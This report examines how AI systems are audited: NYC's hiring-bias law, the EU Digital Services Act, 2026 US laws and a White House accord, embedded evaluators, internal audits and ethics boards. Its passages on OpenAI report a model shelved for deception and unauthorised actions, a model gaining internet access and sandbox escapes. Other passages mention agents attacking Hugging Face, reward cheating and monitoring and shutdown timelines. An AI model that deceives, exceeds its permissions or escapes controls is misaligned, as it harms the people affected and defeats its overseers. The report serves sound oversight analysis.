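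Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the ad library and Meta's platforms. This removed some real scams, but it also cleaned up the results that regulators were likely to see.

Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 300 of them. If the company deletes those 300, the regulators will find none, although 97% of the scams remain.

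Meta denied any intention to mislead. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that staff check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer on the platform, as Identity Week reported. Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50%. The first argument works only if the searches are a fair sample of all advertisements, which is unlikely when the keywords are chosen because regulators favour them. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it does not depend on those keywords. But it misses scams that users fail to recognise, and Meta supplied the figure.

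Godinot and colleagues cite the case as a reason to hide an auditor's questions from the company. They argue that Meta avoided a regulatory crackdown without paying for systematic checks on advertisers. However, the cheating they analyse mathematically involves a company altering its answers. Meta actually deleted those advertisements, so the library could accurately show that they were gone, and check questions designed to expose false answers would not have revealed a problem.

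Regulators could have made the tactic less useful by changing their keywords often, or by sampling advertisements at random from the whole collection. They would still have had trouble discovering the tactic, which Reuters learned of from internal documents.

### Rare failures and closed records

Outside auditors have done best with common failures that they could compare with a known outcome. If a chatbot gets 14% of voting questions wrong, 300 well-chosen questions will usually put the measured rate within about four percentage points of the true one. A rare failure would take far more questions to find, by the rule of three. It may also be hard to recognise if there is no diagnosis or official list to compare it with.

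Some failures never reach customers at all. No amount of testing ChatGPT from outside would have revealed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The more common obstacle is a lack of access to company records. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies along with audits by journalists, governments, law firms and others. They note that auditors with no formal connection to a company typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough examination, lack legal protection and may face retaliation from the company. AlgorithmWatch also found that limited access to data greatly restricted its work on chatbots other than Copilot.

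The medical researchers got around this because hospitals held the records and had their own reasons to want the answer. When the company that runs the system also keeps the logs, auditors can ask users to donate their data, as some journalists have done. A consumer group could collect refused refund claims from the retailer's customers and have experts judge them again. It might find a rule that the agent had invented, or a type of customer the agent often refused. But customers with a grievance would be the most likely to volunteer, so the group could not work out how often the agent makes mistakes without the retailer's records of the other claims.

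## Audits required by law or by public pledge: the compliance record

A legal duty to be audited should help auditors see closed records, because the company must give them what the audit needs. New York City and the European Union adopted such duties early enough to show how they work in practice. Most other such duties date from 2026.

### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in force since July 2023, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have the software audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about its use, or face civil penalties. The law bars auditors who helped develop or use the software or who have a financial interest in the employer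 or the seller, but the employer or the seller normally pays for the audit.

The city's rules specify the calculation. If the software selects people, the auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. For example, if the software passes 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the selection rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. If the software scores applicants instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

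The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, race or ethnicity, and every combination of the two, but may leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result.

These figures are easy to compute and, unlike most claims about AI systems, easy to check, but they leave a lot out. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, a category of 20 people is just large enough that the auditor has to include it. If the best-performing group has a selection rate of 25% and four of the 20 are selected, the ratio is 0.8. Selecting one more person would raise it to 1.0, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.6.

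The median rule can also hide a disparity. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, all the interviewees could still be men. The ratios also don't measure whether the software picks good candidates, so software that chose at random would do very well on them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the law as its main example of what audit rules leave unspecified. Auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the published summary discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits conducted under the law while building software to automate them. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*,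 lists the impact ratios, the demographic groups covered and the reliability of the data among the problems that other cities should address before copying the law.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

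The law may not have applied to some of the employers, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of them broke it. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside the CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it does not have to publish that decision or its reasons.

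An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such software, may use it in a way that falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. The compliance rate would be 4.6% if all 373 employers without an audit were covered by the law, and 100% if none were. The study's findings are consistent with any rate in that range, a condition Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

An employer's claim that a recruiter really makes the decision is also hard to test from outside. Like the retailer's claim that a manager reviews each large refund, it concerns what staff do, and a recruiter who always follows the score would look the same in the records as one who weighs it carefully.

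The published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be fair, but an employer that saw a worse result could have stopped using the software or decided that the law did not apply, and so never published the audit. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios.

### The state's check on the city's enforcement

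The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called this enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review covering July 2023 to June 2025. He criticised the department's handling of complaints and found its compliance checks inaccurate.

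The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are only possible breaches, and the sample is too small to give a reliable citywide rate. The comparison still reflects badly on the department, because a few borderline cases can't explain such a large gap.

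The department had the most trouble where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a notice from the Comptroller's office reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants also have trouble detecting undisclosed AI. If they don't know that software rejected them, they have no reason to complain, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hear of few violations.

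The review made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. Better enforcement would help, but the city could also make it easier to tell why an audit is missing. It could require every large employer to state each year whether it used hiring software and, if so, why the law did or did not apply. Failing to file a statement would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements against employers' records.

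### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is much broader. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and therefore the algorithms that recommend and remove content on them. These companies must assess the "systemic" risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights and elections. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

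The Act has several rules to protect the auditor's independence. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The same firm may audit a company for at most ten years in a row. But the company chooses its auditor and negotiates the price. Factories did the same under Gujarat's old system, where a stricter limit of three years did not prevent false reports.

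The auditor gives one of three overall opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breaches one of 60 obligations therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaches 30, and readers have to check the separate conclusions to tell them apart. The number of negative opinions across the industry would be a very poor measure of how well platforms comply.

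Unlike New York's law, the Act requires the company to respond if the auditor's opinion is not fully positive. The auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to report what it has done about them or justify doing something else. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but must then send regulators the complete version and explain the cuts.

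The weak point is the standard that auditors apply. A New York auditor calculates an exact but narrow number, while a European auditor has to judge whether a platform was "diligent" in identifying risks to democracy. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the Act does not prescribe how a platform should study a constantly changing algorithm, which leaves companies a great deal of freedom. An auditor could confirm that a company held the right meetings and wrote the right documents without learning how the algorithm affects people.

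Terzis and colleagues expected the large accounting firms to shape the new market. They warned that these firms would standardise the work, and that more ambitious methods from academic research could be neglected amid subcontracting, tight deadlines and the firms' other business. They wrote before the platforms published their first audits in late 2024 and relied on the texts of the laws, companies' responses to official consultations and the services that audit firms advertise, so they identified a risk but did not measure how often it occurs.

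The Act also lets independent researchers whom regulators have vetted request data from a platform to study systemic risks. The platform must provide the data or an effective alternative. Because these researchers choose their own questions and the platform does not pay them, they can look into matters that a company's auditor covered badly or not at all.

### State laws passed in 2026

The American laws of 2026 mostly cover frontier models. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises four of them. The coalition is not neutral, since its staff advised on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones.

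| Law | What it does | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | How well audits will work in practice |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors | The standards themselves |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits | Whether registration will show that an auditor is competent |
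| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law | The licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027 |

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to get an audit. Its law also requires them to publish a safety framework, updated every year, that covers catastrophic risks, the measures against them, cybersecurity and internal governance. This gives the auditor something definite to check, but developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can more easily show that it kept its promises.

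California is deciding who may audit and how before it requires anyone to be audited. Illinois has instead required audits before any state has defined them. A frontier developer could therefore satisfy the Illinois requirement with an auditor that California later declines to register.

Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on each set of accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The example also shows the limits of reputation, because Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite its good name and suffered only because others discovered the fraud. If an AI auditor misses a hidden fault, nobody may ever find out.

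### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should have

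- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

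The pact's wording reflects the year's incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies undertook to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The fourth layer also addresses a weakness seen at OpenAI, where early signs of the attack on Hugging Face did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A board committee that hears directly from auditors might learn of such a problem sooner, if the auditors find out about it.

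The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, but named no members.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company promised to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce a plan for technical controls by that date. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

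A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies will also have a large part in writing those standards, since the accord has them meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledge also does not say how deep the audit should go. A few weeks of black-box tests, which Brundage and colleagues would put at their lowest assurance level, might be enough to fulfill the pledge.

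In January, observers will be able to check whether six companies have hired six auditors, but they will need much longer to learn whether the auditors found anything.

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and that competitors will not trust each other to do this unless somebody can verify it. As a first step, he proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

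Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for other companies. Its reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads that remark as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

Permanent access would remove some of the limits on time and scope that METR faced at OpenAI. An evaluator with year-round access can ask about an alert the week it happens. Expecting an outsider's questions can also lead a company to search more carefully, as it did with Anthropic's fourth incident.

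Amodei cites banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors answer to a regulator that can impose penalties, and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that Amodei's view of what auditors need was "extremely naive". In his experience, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand.

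Chiodo's other objection, which is in tension with this one, is that evaluators who work at the company will go to staff drinks, make friends and then find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Familiarity is hard to avoid when auditors have long conversations with staff every day. A company could reduce the problem by replacing the embedded team regularly, or by having colleagues who never work on site write the conclusions. Neither measure would solve the problem of evaluators needing the company's goodwill to stay.

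### Who may cut what from the report

The evaluators Amodei proposes would have the right to publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to remove information in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial interests to decide what gets cut.

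Some redaction is hard to avoid, because a report that explained exactly how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. The exception for proprietary information is more troubling, because it overlaps with what the evaluators are meant to examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information as an example of commercially sensitive material, but Amodei wants evaluators to assess how the company trains its models.

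Anthropic's decision to leave a type of training out of Claude Mythos 5 shows how publishing an evaluator's findings could conflict with protecting a company's training methods. Anthropic later called the decision a mistake and explained it publicly. If an embedded evaluator had reached the same conclusion first, Anthropic could have objected that the evaluator's explanation revealed its training methods. The evaluator might then have been free to publish the criticism but not the facts that supported it.

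The Digital Services Act requires companies that cut material from a published audit report to send regulators the uncut version, with reasons for each cut. No regulator receives uncut reports on Anthropic in this way. Until one does, evaluators could at least publish how much the company removed and whether the cuts affected their conclusions, as METR did after its work at OpenAI.

### Who counts as independent

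Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture sells many other services, which makes it closer to the kind of firm that worries Terzis and colleagues.

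METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints that its staff are too close to those companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

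These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong. People in the field reply that the field is small and that former employees are among those best able to test the models. An auditor from outside this circle may be more independent but know less. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complained to Curi that many evaluations look only at performance.

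Anthropic had earlier proposed legislation to limit companies' influence over who evaluates them. The proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require a developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", where companies pick the most lenient one. The assignment system resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, though there a central fund also paid them. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own evaluators, and Anthropic has also chosen its own.

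In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes that the law require both audits and embedded evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, gave Curi the main argument for this when he said that companies' current disclosures are useful but depend on their goodwill.

### What a mandate has to get right

In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment in principle, arguing that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff would miss. But it also considers assessing AI systems an unsolved problem, and a law that requires an audit does not supply a method for doing it. Tests often fail to measure what their designers intend, nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and experts disagree about which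 risks matter most.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment scheme could overlook the most important ways in which risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The group thinks New York's law was probably too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

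The 2026 schemes could fail on the second count. The Illinois framework covers catastrophic risks, and the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These deserve attention, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that the cybersecurity threat is real. But an auditor could do everything either scheme appears to require without checking whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong date or a retailer's agent refuses honest customers.

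An audit that fails by protecting the company is harder to spot, because a badly designed audit produces the same kind of certificate as a good one. An employer with a published impact ratio of 0.9 can cite it when a rejected applicant complains, even if the audit pooled data from other employers. The rules allow pooled data if the employer contributed its own data or had not used the software before. The applicant would need to know what the auditor left out, and the people best placed to tell them work for the auditor, the software's seller or the employer.

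## Case reports: safety staff inside AI companies

A company's own staff can examine an AI system while their colleagues are still building it. They can read the training data, test unfinished versions and ask an engineer why a filter exists. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits tend to begin only after release, when the system has already affected people. Staff who find a serious fault early can argue for dropping the system before customers depend on it.

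But staff also depend on the company for their pay and careers, and they rarely make the final decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote an early, detailed procedure for auditing AI inside a company. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where internal audits were already routine. To illustrate the procedure, they imagined a consultancy with two clients, one that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and another that wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

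| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might learn about the photo booth |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, which company principles apply and whom it could harm | The likely harms are inconvenience and excluded customers |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people building it, and start a list of ways it could fail | People with autism, or from cultures with different customs about smiling, may not trigger the camera |
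| Artifact collection | Gather documents on the data and the model, and have missing ones written | More than three-quarters of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways listed, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity | The booth works less well for some groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | The engineers could use more varied photographs, or let customers choose whether to turn the smile trigger on |

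The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in safety engineering. For the child-abuse tool, these failures include a false alarm, which could separate a family, and a missed case, which could leave a child in danger. The last stage might end with the company stalling or cancelling this project.

The auditors also keep a file of all the documents, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. Medical-device makers must keep a similar file by law.

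The procedure lets management decide which systems to audit and what results are acceptable, such as how much worse the booth may work for one group than for another. The company also writes the principles that the auditors apply, much as developers write their own safety frameworks under the Illinois law. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and could end up managing its reputation. They see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. The paper explains how to do an audit, but both of its clients are invented, so it provides no evidence of how often audits find faults.

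### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In 2021, Twitter published the numbers from an internal audit of the AI model it had used since 2018 to crop photographs in users' timelines. The model, trained on records of people's eye movements, scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look there first. The software then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crop kept a white person and cut out a Black person.

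Twitter tested its image-cropping model for racial and gender bias before launch and found none. According to *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff joined pairs of faces into single images and checked which face the model favoured, with 200 trials for each pair of groups.

After the complaints, three Twitter employees ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They used 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison. An unbiased model would choose each group 50% of the time. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the model departed from that rate by 8 percentage points in favour of women over men, and by 4 points in favour of white people over Black people. The racial gap was 7 points among women and 2 among men.

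The first test may have missed the bias because it was too small. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. If the model really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the bias only about one time in five. The first test also used different photographs, so its size may not be the whole explanation.

With 10,000 trials the margin falls to one point, but only for this collection of photographs. The collection included just 213 pictures of white women, so the same faces came up many times. Its celebrity portraits also may not resemble the pictures people usually post.

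Unlike users, who saw only the finished crops, the auditors could see the model's scores, so they could look for causes of the bias as well as measure it. When they scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They speculated that light skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the collection. They also found that different people in a picture often had nearly equal scores. Since the software always used the highest score, a tiny difference could decide who was cropped out of the preview.

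Yee and colleagues recommended removing this kind of cropping instead of correcting the percentages, because people would have no choice about how they appeared even if the model were perfectly balanced. Twitter began testing full display of standard-sized photographs in March 2021 and extended it to all users of its phone apps by May. Twitter had "largely abandoned" the algorithm, according to KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it's ditching it*.

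The audit may not have caused the change. In October 2020, before the new results were in, Twitter had already said it wanted to rely less on automated cropping. Users had found the fault first, and the audit confirmed that their examples were part of a pattern. Twitter released the code so that outsiders could repeat the work.

### OpenAI holds back a model

In 2026, OpenAI's staff twice found faults in models before customers could use them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first case. Employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and then restored limited access.

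In the second case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

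The fault was therefore closely tied to the model's main attraction. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A company under commercial pressure might easily have excused the same behaviour as determination.

This is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI normally behaves, because the company was already under close scrutiny. It had paused training the week before, and its president was expected at the White House the next day. Outsiders would need the test results and the pass mark to judge whether OpenAI's standard was strict enough.

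The decision delayed OpenAI only briefly. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Comparing both models' results on the same tests would show how much of the problem OpenAI had fixed.

### The September pause and safety cases

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had already stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. During the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported, and the company itself decided when it had reached that point.

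According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now runs frontier training offline, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

When stopping a job depends on human judgement, the decision can take much longer than the shutdown. According to Fortune, monitoring tools are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm begins only after that alert. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone has to order a shutdown, which takes effect in 35 seconds.

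OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new training environment. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists three kinds of weakness the models found: escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings gave staff specific weaknesses to fix, but they don't show that no others remain, since a model may overlook one that a later, more capable model will find.

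An auditor normally has to find a fault before work stops, but a safety case requires the developer to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to continue. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. In it, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misbehaviour.

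OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework. It conceded that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds complexity. By November it required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

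These reviews will be weak if reviewers cannot block the training. The people who write a safety case usually want the training to go ahead. If leaders can overrule a reviewer who rejects the case, as they can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the new requirement creates a record of the argument but gives reviewers no veto.

### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic lets some reviewers read the passages it removes from its public risk reports. It first did this with a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations using it (Anthropic, 2025). The report concluded that the risk of such sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an outside evaluator, read the complete text. Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate and included their reviews with the report.

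This partly addresses the worry that a company will cut whatever embarrasses it. Readers cannot see the missing passages, but they can find out what two groups of critics thought of the cuts. An internal team also has more influence if it can criticise its employer in a published review rather than only in a private memo.

The reviewers could only advise, and Anthropic edited the report in response, mainly to clarify the situation as it stood in August. The edits introduced no new safeguards. Anthropic had released Opus 4 before the review began, so the reviewers could not delay the release.

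Anthropic continued the practice in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview dated 7 April. The internal team and other technical employees could read the full text, which Anthropic said it would also show to some outside reviewers. The company called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, staff checked training tasks for ways a model could earn rewards by cheating, but did not catch every flawed task in time. Anthropic thought the errors posed no significant risk with this model but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable ones. Outsiders testing the finished model would have had little chance of finding these errors.

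Even reviewers who read every word of an unredacted report depend on what the company knows. Anthropic argued in April that if earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, staff would have expected to see warning signs. But nobody at Anthropic had yet noticed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems during a test in January. The incident shows that the record behind the argument was incomplete, though not that the model had such goals. No reviewer could have discovered this gap from the unredacted report.

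### Staff who left

Some employees have left after concluding that their employer would not listen. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote both Gender Shades and the five-stage audit procedure, left Google in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

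The dispute was about a publication, not whether to release a product, but it still matters for internal audits because an employer that controls what its researchers publish also controls much of what outsiders can learn from them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Coxon's warning is too broad to check easily against any particular decision by either company.

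David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

There is some evidence for both views. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its training, but the company's staff had let a hacking test continue after warnings in June. A company may respond firmly once its failures are public but still miss quieter warnings.

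Resignations can add to that public pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists them among the events that preceded OpenAI's discussion of a voluntary slowdown in September. Warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents came at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the resignations contributed.

The public mostly hears about internal oversight when a company announces it has stopped something or when an employee resigns in protest. If leaders release a model over their staff's objections and nobody resigns, outsiders may never know. Outsiders can't tell from the GPT-6.1 Astra decision alone whether OpenAI's leaders always follow their safety staff's advice or follow it one time in ten.

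OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leaders approve or reject. The company could provide some of the missing information by publishing the number rejected each year and letting an outside auditor check it against the group's records. That number would not include faults that staff never found or objections they never put in writing. Publishing it might also tempt leaders to discourage recommendations they expected to reject, so the auditor would need to interview the group's members too.

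## Case reports: advisory and oversight boards

Unlike a company's safety staff, members of an outside board usually have other jobs and can resign without losing their livelihood. What they can do with that freedom depends on who appoints them, what they may see, whether the organisation must consult them, whether it must follow their advice, and whether they may publish it. If the refund retailer's managers picked the members, chose what to show them and kept their advice confidential, customers would learn almost nothing from the board's existence.

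### Google's eight-member council

In 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people to advise it on the ethical problems of AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for her removal because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

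The council's collapse shows how little protection a board has if the company that appoints it can also abolish it. It isn't evidence about whether such boards find faults, because the council never had time to review anything.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the largest US producer of police body cameras, founded an AI ethics board that had more support than most such boards. From 2019 to 2022, the Policing Project, founded by the law professor and board member Barry Friedman, ran the board's meetings, helped with its research and produced its public reports.

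The board's first report, in June 2019, dealt with face recognition. Axon agreed in response not to develop face-matching products, given the state of the technology, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. The second report, that October, called for regulation of automated licence-plate readers, a market Axon had said it would enter. Members later also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on plate readers. They acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice at other times.

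The evidence for these successes comes mainly from the board's own members and staff, and Axon might have made some of the same decisions anyway. The decisions all concerned what Axon should build, sell or support. Experts can judge such questions from a description of the product, without testing it.

In the spring of 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

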